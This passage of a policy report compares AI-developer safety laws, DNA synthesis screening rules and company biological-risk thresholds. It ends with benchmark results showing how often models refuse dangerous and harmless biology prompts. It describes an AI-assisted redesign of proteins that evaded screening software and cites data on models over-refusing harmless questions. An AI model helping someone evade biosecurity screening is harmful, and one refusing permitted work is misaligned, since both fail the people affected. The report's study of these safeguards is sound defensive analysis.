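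The final law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains neither the prohibition nor the right to see unredacted protocols, and its penalties are a tenth of the earlier ones. It follows California's law closely, though it requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. It also creates an office that can write rules and require further reports, within the Department of Financial Services. The powers spelled out in the law concern reporting and publication, so the office would probably struggle to use them to impose a minimum safeguard. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office to operate a frontier model in New York. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers ownership and contact details rather than safety.

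ARI is therefore right that SB 53 mainly holds a company to its own framework, and New York's law now does the same. Even so, a company breaks the law if its framework promises classifiers on all its traffic and it leaves them off for some users. The statutes also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Executives have to think harder about a sentence in a safety report if it can lead to a lawsuit. But the laws also give companies a reason to promise less, because they punish broken promises without requiring any particular promise.

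The laws could also support a common standard, because they require each framework to explain how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If evaluators and companies agreed on a biological standard, every large developer would have to say publicly how it addressed that standard, and any developer that wrote it into its framework would have to comply with it. A developer could still leave the standard out and explain why.

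Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor must be competent in the safety of frontier models, report whether the developer has substantially complied, and explain each deviation. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the report and sends it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

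The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a text that predates the signed act, gives the auditor access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. An auditor with this access could well find a gap like the one in Anthropic's contractor chats, provided the company's framework had promised to cover such chats.

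However, the auditor checks whether the company met the act's requirements, and on safeguards the act requires only that the company follow the framework it wrote. A developer with a lenient biological threshold and a weak classifier could therefore pass every year. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so even with a fixed fee, an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Illinois could reduce that problem by assigning auditors itself.

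### Europe's stronger powers and Washington's voluntary ones

The EU AI Act comes closest to supplying all three powers. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The preamble lists lower barriers to developing biological weapons among the dangers.

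The details are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Developers may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. But each signatory defines its own risk tiers and explains which level it considers acceptable, so the Code does not set a common minimum for biological thresholds either. A developer that does not sign is still bound by the Act and must show that it complies in some other way.

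The EU's AI Act differs from the American laws in what officials can do when they disagree with a company. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model. Under Article 93, it can call on the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that does not comply, a power that took effect in August 2026 under the Act's timetable. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. California's $1 million maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the state counts as large, which has revenue just over $500 million.

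The two federal instruments of 2026 are voluntary. A developer that declines to take part in model testing under the executive order breaks no law. President Trump signed the White House accord in September with the heads of six technology companies. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An external auditor could be useful even under a voluntary accord, but, as supporters of legislation complain, a company could dismiss its auditor after a bad report and face embarrassment but no penalty.

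### Verification organisations and safe harbours

A state might have the legal power to inspect a frontier model but no staff who can do it. Independent verification organisations (IVOs) are meant to solve this. They are private or non-profit assessors that the state designates as competent to examine models, so officials need to supervise only a handful of assessors.

California's version changed a great deal on its way into law. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, a bill tracker's summary of an earlier version, describes certified models whose developers might be protected from lawsuits. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) describes a new state commission on AI standards and safety, and names the organisation Fathom as the bill's source. An analysis for the California State Assembly refers to assessments against an "advanced safety standard".

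The law that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not include the commission, the protection from lawsuits or the advanced standard. It gives an existing state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider an IVO's expertise, independence and conflicts of interest, and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. An IVO may charge the developer market rates, but not a fee that depends on the result. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and funding.

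The California law signed alongside AB 1405 explicitly states that developers don't have to hire an auditor, and it does not mention biological weapons. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that a 2025 version of the bill would have cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year.

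California has thus set up a scheme for vetting assessors but does not require developers to hire them. Illinois will require large developers to use auditors from the same date, 1 January 2028, but has no comparable scheme for designating them. A developer could sensibly meet Illinois's requirement by hiring an organisation that California had vetted. If this happened in several states, California's criteria might become a national minimum for auditors, though not for safeguards.

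Virginia's 2026 legislation directed the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study whether an IVO scheme is feasible, according to SecureBio. Developers would volunteer their systems for testing against safety benchmarks, and systems that passed would receive a seal of approval. A seal might sway a hospital or university choosing between two models, but it would do little about a developer that didn't apply because it expected to fail, or about a user looking for the model with the fewest restrictions.

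SecureBio proposes two ways to strengthen the incentive at the federal level. The government would require independent biological evaluations of any model it buys or uses, and it would give some protection from liability, known as a safe harbour, to developers that submit their models to testing and deal with the risks it reveals. SecureBio reasons that developers already fear lawsuits if their models contribute to real harm, and that this protection would persuade them to look for problems before release. At present, a company may worry that a test result will later be used as evidence that it knew of the danger.

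A safe harbour must require developers to deal with the risks they find, because one that rewarded testing alone would protect a company that found a serious flaw and released the model anyway. Someone must therefore judge whether the company did enough. If developers could choose the IVO that made this judgement, they might look for the most lenient one, and people harmed in an attack could lose their claim to compensation because of a poor assessment.

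SB 813 is more cautious. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A careful developer can show the audit to the court, and a victim can still argue that the audit was bad or the release reckless. This gives developers less certainty, so fewer may seek audits. The incentive is even weaker for biological weapons, because the damage from a pandemic could far exceed everything a company owns. The company would then have less to fear from a lawsuit than the size of the harm suggests, and so less to gain from a safe harbour. For this risk, liability can supplement inspection but is a poor replacement for it.

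SecureBio also wants a national rule that keeps advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default. Unlike a safe harbour, this would set a minimum safeguard for everyone. Officials would have to define "advanced" and decide who counts as verified.

### Objections

Legislators may fix a method in law just before researchers discover that it does not work. Anterola and colleagues show that this danger is real in biology. They estimate the annual harm from a type of attack by multiplying the expected number of attempts a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a success. They calculate this with and without AI, then take the difference to estimate the harm AI adds. They also include a factor for how the developer releases the model, which is 1 for a public service, lower if only vetted users have access, and possibly higher than 1 if anyone can download the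 weights.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there are two attempts a year, that each has a 0.1% chance of success without a particular AI model and 0.3% with it, and that a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The model then raises expected deaths from 20 a year to 60, an increase of 40. If both probabilities are ten times lower, the increase is 4, and if they are ten times higher, it is 400. A law that allowed no more than 50 extra expected deaths a year would pass or fail the same model depending on which guess the regulator used. Anterola and colleagues found the biological evidence too limited to support any such figure.

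This is a good argument against writing a number into a statute, but not against giving an authority powers. Officials can inspect a company's records without agreeing on the probability of an attack. They could also require stronger safeguards when a developer can't rule out that its model has crossed a threshold, which is why Anthropic chose to apply them to Claude Opus 4. ARI wants a federal agency that can set standards and revise them. SB 53 only requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions each year and make recommendations, which the legislature may ignore.

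The cost to small developers is less of a problem under the present laws, because only developers with more than $500 million in revenue must write a framework. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish basic facts about it and report critical incidents. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of administration. A future law that required biological testing could be much more expensive, so the revenue threshold, or public funding for tests, would matter more.

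But a company's revenue is a poor guide to the biological danger its models pose. A small company's model can help an attacker as much as a large company's, and California's legislature accepted in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risks. A better rule might depend on what the model can do and let small companies use free or subsidised testers.

Conflict between state and federal law is a more immediate difficulty. Developers already face different deadlines for reporting the same incident, with 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes a tension between such laws and the Trump administration's wish to replace differing state laws with a single federal one. The president had also issued an executive order to limit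 state regulation of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An executive order can't override a state statute, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, but it makes the statutes' future less certain.

Supporters of state action answer that the alternative is no law at all. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, says that California is acting because Washington is "unable or unwilling" to. The states have also prepared for a federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and both California and New York can accept federal incident reports in place of their own. The Illinois text would let a developer satisfy the whole act by complying with a federal law, but only if that law also required independent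 audits.

One federal standard would be simpler for developers and would cover the whole country, but its effect on safety would depend on what it contained. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, it would remove the Illinois audit without setting a common biological minimum. ARI adds that California can amend its law in the next session, while a weak federal law might last for years. ARI also wants federal officials to have legal authority to act in an emergency and a plan for using it. In the Fable 5 case, the Commerce Department seems to have had the authority but no plan, and it reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes.

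An American or European law can reach foreign companies that want customers there, though it cannot bind every developer in the world. New York's law covers any frontier model that a developer deploys or operates in the state, and the EU Act applies to any provider that offers models in the Union, wherever it is based. A foreign chatbot company would have to comply or leave those markets, and most would find leaving expensive.

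This leverage largely disappears with an open-weight model from a developer with no office, revenue or assets in the country. Officials could forbid local companies to host it, but copies would remain available elsewhere, and nobody can recall downloaded copies. Laws on developers can still reduce the number of dangerous models and keep the strongest commercial ones behind safeguards, but they cannot stop a person who has obtained an unprotected model from using it. That person would still need physical materials, and a rule on sellers of synthetic DNA would apply whichever model the person had used.

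## The case for putting the common rule on DNA suppliers

Laboratories often order synthetic DNA online from specialised companies. The customer sends a sequence as text, and the company makes and ships the DNA. Supporters of a common rule for these companies want stronger oversight at the point where digital designs become physical, according to SlashGear's *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make*.

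Such a rule would require a DNA company to find out whether an order contains something dangerous and whether the buyer has a good reason to want it. The company would not have to estimate how much a chatbot helps a novice, a problem that makes standards for AI developers hard to write.

### The June 2026 letter

In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking American legislators for such a rule. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the Institute for Progress, organised it, according to Quartz (2026). The other signatories include biologists, former national security officials and the chief executives of two DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, according to the full text in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

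The signatories want the law to cover companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA or make synthesis machines. These companies would have to check whether requests contain dangerous sequences and verify that customers are legitimate before shipping. DNA sellers would also have to keep records of orders so that investigators could trace a threat that got past screening. The signatories expect the records to deter some attackers too. They ask Congress to act in its current session and suggest that states consider their own requirements, based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

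The law the signatories propose would place no requirements on AI developers, such as testing models, running classifiers or publishing safety frameworks. Semafor reported that the executives had called for laws "to prevent AI being used to create bioweapons", which is much broader than what they signed. The signatories cite AI as a reason for urgency. They point out that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields, but they call the evidence on present-day danger "genuinely mixed". They add that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. This probably helped the organisers recruit people who disagree about AI, such as Altman and Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*.

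The AI executives were endorsing a rule whose costs would fall almost entirely on another industry. That is a reason to be cautious about their motives, but it is a weak objection to the rule, since leading companies in that industry want it too. A DNA company that screens its orders pays for software and staff, and may lose impatient customers to a competitor that doesn't screen. Anthropic describes the same collective-action problem among AI developers, but in this case some of the companies under pressure have asked Congress to bind them all. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, the chief executive of a DNA company argues that rules without auditing and consequences are only voluntary guidelines.

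The letter also does not show that its signatories think supplier rules are enough. In the same month, Anthropic asked governments to require testing by AI developers. Christine Wormuth, who heads NTI and signed the letter, writes that DNA screening "is not the only guardrail we should rely on" and recommends managed access to risky tools as another.

### What a supplier checks

Software first compares the ordered sequence with databases of known organisms and toxins to find "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) describes the "best match" method that the US health department recommended in its 2010 guidance. The supplier takes each stretch of 200 base pairs, the paired chemical letters of DNA, and looks for the closest known sequence. It does the same for the proteins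 that the stretch could encode when read in each of six possible ways.

A match doesn't prove bad intent, because a vaccine laboratory may need part of a dangerous virus. So the supplier also checks who the customer is and whether the order fits their work. This check resembles the vetting for trusted access to AI models and has the same weakness. But the DNA supplier has more to check, because it normally has a delivery address and an order for a specific thing, while a chatbot company may have only an account and an ambiguous question.

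Later guidance from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, covers more than the first sale. Under this guidance, customers who pass on material containing a sequence of concern should verify the recipient, and everyone involved should keep records of the transfer. Manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, should identify sequences of concern before the machine produces them.

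### Voluntary screening and two tests of it

Researchers showed in 2002 that they could make poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates the first private efforts to prevent misuse to that experiment, and the first screening software for DNA companies to the mid-2000s. In 2009, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common protocol for screening orders and customers and share a database of regulated pathogens. The US government issued guidance a year later, which was also voluntary.

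The industry had a common standard well before AI developers wrote their first safety frameworks. But companies did not have to join the consortium, and no federal law required them to screen.

Edison, Toner and Esvelt, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested the arrangement in an exercise they reported in 2024. With the FBI's approval, they ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers in the name of an organisation that did no laboratory experiments. Thirty-six of the suppliers filled the orders.

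The researchers had disguised their orders, so the result does not show that suppliers would miss 95% of ordinary requests for dangerous DNA. Turning fragments into a working virus would also take much more work. But a serious attacker would try to avoid detection too, and most suppliers failed to catch the disguised orders. The number of companies that say they screen is therefore a poor measure of protection. A binding rule that only required suppliers to own screening software could have produced much the same result, so the design of the audits matters as much as the legal duty.

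The second test was of the screening software. In a paper published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, a group led from Microsoft, tested whether AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening programs would no longer recognise them. They used openly available design tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. They made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been harmful.

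The programs did not reliably detect the redesigned sequences. The researchers told the software's developers before publishing, and together they wrote and distributed a fix. According to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, the programs then detected about 97% of the variants that the researchers thought most likely to work, but some of these still got through.

This repair is an encouraging precedent for AI developers, who have no common procedure for sharing jailbreaks. A few screening programs serve many DNA suppliers, so a small group could fix a flaw across much of the industry without publishing instructions for exploiting it. Relying on so few programs also means that one flaw can expose many suppliers at once. Although the repair was well coordinated, it helped only suppliers that screened orders and kept their software up to date, because no one could make the others install screening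 software or updates.

Lists of dangerous sequences also need constant revision. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that static lists will not be enough once people can easily design new organisms, though it places that ability well beyond current AI. Suppliers will then need to predict what a sequence does, which is much harder than finding a similar one in a database.

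### Federal money as a lever

The US government first put pressure on suppliers through their customers. In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released a framework that required federally funded life scientists to buy only from suppliers that screened their orders, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers could choose their own screening software, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains, and largely vouched for their own compliance.

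In May 2025, President Trump ordered a revision of the 2024 framework. His order called for enforcement mechanisms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The replacement came 15 months late, which left suppliers facing a stricter standard that the 2024 framework had set for 13 October 2026. They would have to detect sequences for what they do, not only for what they resemble. Eleven days before that date, the government still had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this (Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*).

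The White House finally issued its *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main terms. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the single letters of DNA or RNA, with software that NIST has verified;
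- verify its customers and report suspicious orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening program has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers with simulated attacks. The screening programs will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

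A violation of the policy can bring immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Under the policy, a false claim of compliance also risks liability under the law against defrauding the government. These terms are far stricter than those of the 2024 framework and will take full effect in October 2027.

But the penalties affect only people who want federal money. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy from a supplier that does not screen. A supplier with both kinds of customer may find it simplest to screen everybody, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. An attacker with no federal grant can look for a supplier like that. The executive branch can also revise the policy, which depends on NIST funding that Congress may not provide.

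*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting, describes further gaps found by scientists who welcomed the policy. Esvelt worries about orders too short for the rule to cover and purchases spread across several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, since manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back old ones but do not have to. She also points out that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, which weakens the claim that every dangerous design must pass through a DNA supplier.

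### What an act of Congress would add

Before the new policy appeared, ARI's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) warned that "policy whiplash" between administrations could discourage suppliers from investing in screening, and asked Congress to write the funding requirement into law with a process for updating it. A statute limited to federally funded buyers would last longer than a policy, but it would not cover any more buyers.

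The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, introduced by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would apply to anyone who sells synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, whoever pays for the research. It would provide the three powers that most laws on AI developers lack. The Commerce Department would decide which sequences are dangerous. Auditors would examine how suppliers had handled orders and customers, and would send test orders at random intervals. A court could order a supplier to stop violating the rules and impose damages of up to $750,000 on a company or $500,000 on an individual.

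Suppliers would also have to be able to submit information about suspicious orders to a shared system for detecting dangerous purchases split among several companies. No supplier can reliably detect this pattern alone. The bill would protect the confidentiality of customer information in these submissions.

The proposal includes measures to limit the burden on research. Established universities could receive faster reviews, and clearly harmless products would need no customer check. The department would have to update its rules at least every two years, so Congress would not write a fixed technical method into law. Supporters of flexible rules for AI developers want a similar arrangement, in which legislators create the duty and an expert body revises the test.

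The introduced text differs from the letter's request in one respect. The signatories want suppliers to keep records of orders, and SlashGear reports that the bill would require this, but the text does not explicitly do so. An auditor would need some records to check past orders, though the bill does not say how long suppliers must keep them. NTI also wants Congress to cover sales to foreign customers, which the Senate text does not mention.

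Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November. The U.S. Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation in January 2026. A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both will lapse unless Congress acts before its term ends in January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them into one bill and pass it early in the next Congress, which is later than the signatories of the June letter had hoped.

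| Measure | Who has to follow it | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gene synthesis consortium's protocol | Member companies | Voluntary |
| 2010 health department guidance and later versions | Nobody | Voluntary |
| 2024 federal framework | Federally funded buyers | Replaced |
| November 2026 national policy | Federally funded buyers, and suppliers that want their business | Phasing in until October 2027 |
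| S. 3741 | Anyone selling to people in the United States | In a Senate committee |
| H.R. 10197 | Depends on the final text | In a House committee |

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed duties for suppliers in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses these efforts alongside New Zealand's and suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to American customers. That would not help with a supplier that sells only in a country without a rule.

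Even supporters do not expect complete coverage soon. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on DNA security, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). In the MIT exercise, only two of 38 suppliers, about 5%, declined to fill the orders. Even if the first target were met, up to a fifth of suppliers might still not screen, and an attacker would need only one. Sentinel Bio's plan therefore includes keeping attackers uncertain about which suppliers are lax. Public scorecards would be useful to customers and legislators, but they could also show attackers which suppliers to try.

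### Whether supplier rules can replace model safeguards

RAND's report *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, published in August 2026, examines how much protection any single barrier can provide. Its researchers compared what different kinds of attacker could do at each step from first idea to finished weapon, then asked where countermeasures would slow them down. Deanna Lee, who interviewed the lead author, Steph Guerra, for a RAND podcast (2026), describes the report as focused on events at least ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic.

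*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Axios, 2026) groups RAND's nine proposed mitigations under four aims: managing access to dangerous information, disrupting access to materials, detecting misuse early and deterring attackers. DNA screening mainly disrupts access to materials, while model safeguards manage access to information and help detect misuse. Guerra also wants tiered access to the biological datasets most open to misuse, which neither chatbot classifiers nor DNA suppliers control. Academic researchers now publish many of these datasets freely.

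RAND's strategy depends heavily on who the attacker is. Controls on information or materials might stop an individual with few resources, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which reproduces the report's main findings. A state or another well-resourced group might get around both, so RAND relies more on deterrence against them. A DNA rule is therefore most promising against the people described in the companies' lower threshold. At the upper threshold, which concerns well-funded expert teams, a supplier's refusal may only cause a delay.

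Guerra gives a more direct reason for keeping safeguards on models. Her team associates three kinds of biological risk with AI, one of which is that a model might help someone bypass the controls on materials. The two layers are then not independent, because a model without safeguards weakens DNA screening.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people try to buy dangerous DNA, and that screening stops 80% of those without a model's help but only 40% of those with it. If model safeguards deny help to 80 people, and all 80 carry on without it, 16 of them get past the screening. So do 12 of the 20 who obtained help, for a total of 28. Without model safeguards, all 100 could have help and 60 would get through. With model safeguards but no DNA screening, all 100 could buy what they wanted. In this example, removing either layer more than doubles the number who could get through, so both are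 worth having.

The example is also a good argument for giving DNA screening priority in dealing with open-weight models. If an unprotected model is freely available, better classifiers on ChatGPT do little to stop its users, while better screening can still reduce the 60. But somebody has to keep testing the screening against new models. Monrad and colleagues, who strongly support screening, say that AI agents may already have made many current protocols inadequate unless they are repaired. They add that screening gene-length orders is not enough by itself because there are new ways of assembling DNA, and that they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being robust. The Senate bill similarly describes screening as a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader strategy.

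A DNA supplier sees an order late in an attacker's preparations, while an AI company may see weeks of earlier questions. RAND's researchers warn that someone who probes several models and approaches several suppliers may look merely odd to each. Combining these signals could reveal a recognisable pattern, but no single organisation can build the system needed to do so. A law on DNA suppliers would cover only half of that system unless AI companies also had to contribute, and sharing reports about innocent biologists would raise greater privacy problems across two industries than within one.

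*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026), by another group of researchers, also recommends measures on both sides. It gives priority to removing dangerous information from models, filtering what biological design tools receive and produce, and paying people to find flaws in safeguards. It also lists enforcing existing controls on materials and checking the records that accompany a design before anyone synthesises it. Checking records would connect safeguards on AI tools with those on DNA synthesis, since a supplier could examine how a customer had produced a design as well as the sequence itself. This would work only if the design tools kept trustworthy records.

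RAND also treats preparation for outbreaks as a deterrent, since an attack is less attractive if doctors can detect and treat the disease quickly. Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab partly for this kind of work. According to a government announcement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, this independent non-profit will use frontier AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The announcement gives the lab no power to regulate models or DNA suppliers, and the two companies are largely contributing the use of their own products.

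## How much company safeguards differ, and whether the weakest decides the risk

A common standard for AI developers would add little if their safeguards were already about equally strong. The companies' written thresholds for when help with known weapons becomes a concern are nearly the same. But when researchers put the same dangerous questions to 52 models, refusal rates ranged from 6% to 96%.

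### Thresholds on paper

Anterola and colleagues compare the wording that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use. The table adds Meta, xAI and a Chinese developer, whose approach appears in Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

| Developer | What calls for stronger biological safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
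| OpenAI (2025), "High" | Meaningful help for novices, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats |
| Google DeepMind (2025), "CBRN uplift level 1" | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta (2025) | Help for small groups of low or moderate skill |
| xAI (2025) | No level of ability; the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests |
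| Shanghai AI Lab (2025) | A "yellow line", an early warning that the model could contribute to a specific threat |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have roughly the same attacker in mind, but Google DeepMind describes that person by resources and the others by skill or training. A trained virologist with no money might count under Google DeepMind's wording but not under OpenAI's. xAI's limit on answers applies without anyone having to prove the model dangerous first, but a model that answered one restricted request in 25 would pass, however much that answer helped.

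Anterola and colleagues warn that the companies agree only on wording, and their verdicts on their own models support this. Anthropic has treated its strongest models as past the lower threshold since Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its threshold, although Gemini 3 Pro triggered an earlier alert and the company added precautionary safeguards to both. Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 Chinese and Western models in 2025 and could not rule out that most of them had crossed its yellow line in biology and chemistry. These were different models, so the verdicts may all be right, but nobody can check that without a common test.

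The companies differ much more at the upper threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets it at a model that can stand in for one of the few specialists able to design a novel weapon. OpenAI's "Critical" level applies if a model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human help. Google DeepMind has published no second biological level. Shanghai AI Lab has a "red line" for outcomes it considers intolerable, and crossing it means suspending development or release.

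The companies also differ in what they must do after a model crosses the upper threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards while a "Critical" model is still in development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses. Neither company has a settled way to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI has published tests meant to rule out that a model is "Critical", but none that would show that it is. Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that, on a literal reading of its wording at the time, "many models already" gave significant help with novel weapons, and it changed the wording a month later.

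OpenAI's thresholds may change soon. In May 2026 the company published a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with its own tiers for biological and related risks, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after a model came close to the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks.

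*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* independently rates twelve companies' written policies on 65 criteria, most borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The widest gap was in governance, where the median company scored 20% and a company that copied the best practice on each criterion would score 75%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

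### How the models respond

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested the models directly with SecureBio's set of 542 prompts, which fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote by hand. The set has 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics, 149 on dual-use research and 144 harmless ones. Many of the harmless prompts are close to the boundary, such as general questions about virology or bioweapons. For ordinary users, models should refuse the 398 dangerous and dual-use prompts and answer the rest.

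The researchers gave each model every prompt ten times. If the company's filter blocked a prompt, they counted it as a refusal. Otherwise, three small models from different companies voted on whether the reply contained the substance of what the user had asked for. Dangerous information with a warning counted as an answer, and a vague reply counted as a refusal. Each model's two scores were the share of dangerous prompts it refused and the share of harmless prompts it answered.

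The researchers also retested four of the models on 2 July 2026, some weeks after the first run:

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9%, then 95.0% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2%, then 68.0% | about 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2%, then 52.3% | about 98% or more |
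| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5%, then 73.5% | about 98% or more |
| GPT-oss 120B (open-weight) | 47.1% | about 98% or more |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | 33.4% | about 98% or more |
| Mistral's three models | 9–10% | about 98% or more |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | 5.6% | about 98% or more |

SecureBio later ran BioTIER on OpenAI's next flagship model. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones.

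Claude models refused the largest number of dangerous prompts, but the two strictest refused more than a fifth of the harmless ones. Most of these mistaken refusals involved borderline questions rather than ordinary biology. Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many dangerous prompts as Sonnet 4.6 but answered at least ten percentage points more of the harmless ones, so strictness alone does not explain how many legitimate users a company turns away.

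Products from one company can differ as much as products from rivals. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with ASL-3 protections, refused just over 90% of the dangerous prompts. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside it under ASL-2, refused 28.1%. The threshold decision Anthropic's executives made in May 2025 therefore greatly affected what users could get, and a single score for the company would not show the difference between the two models.

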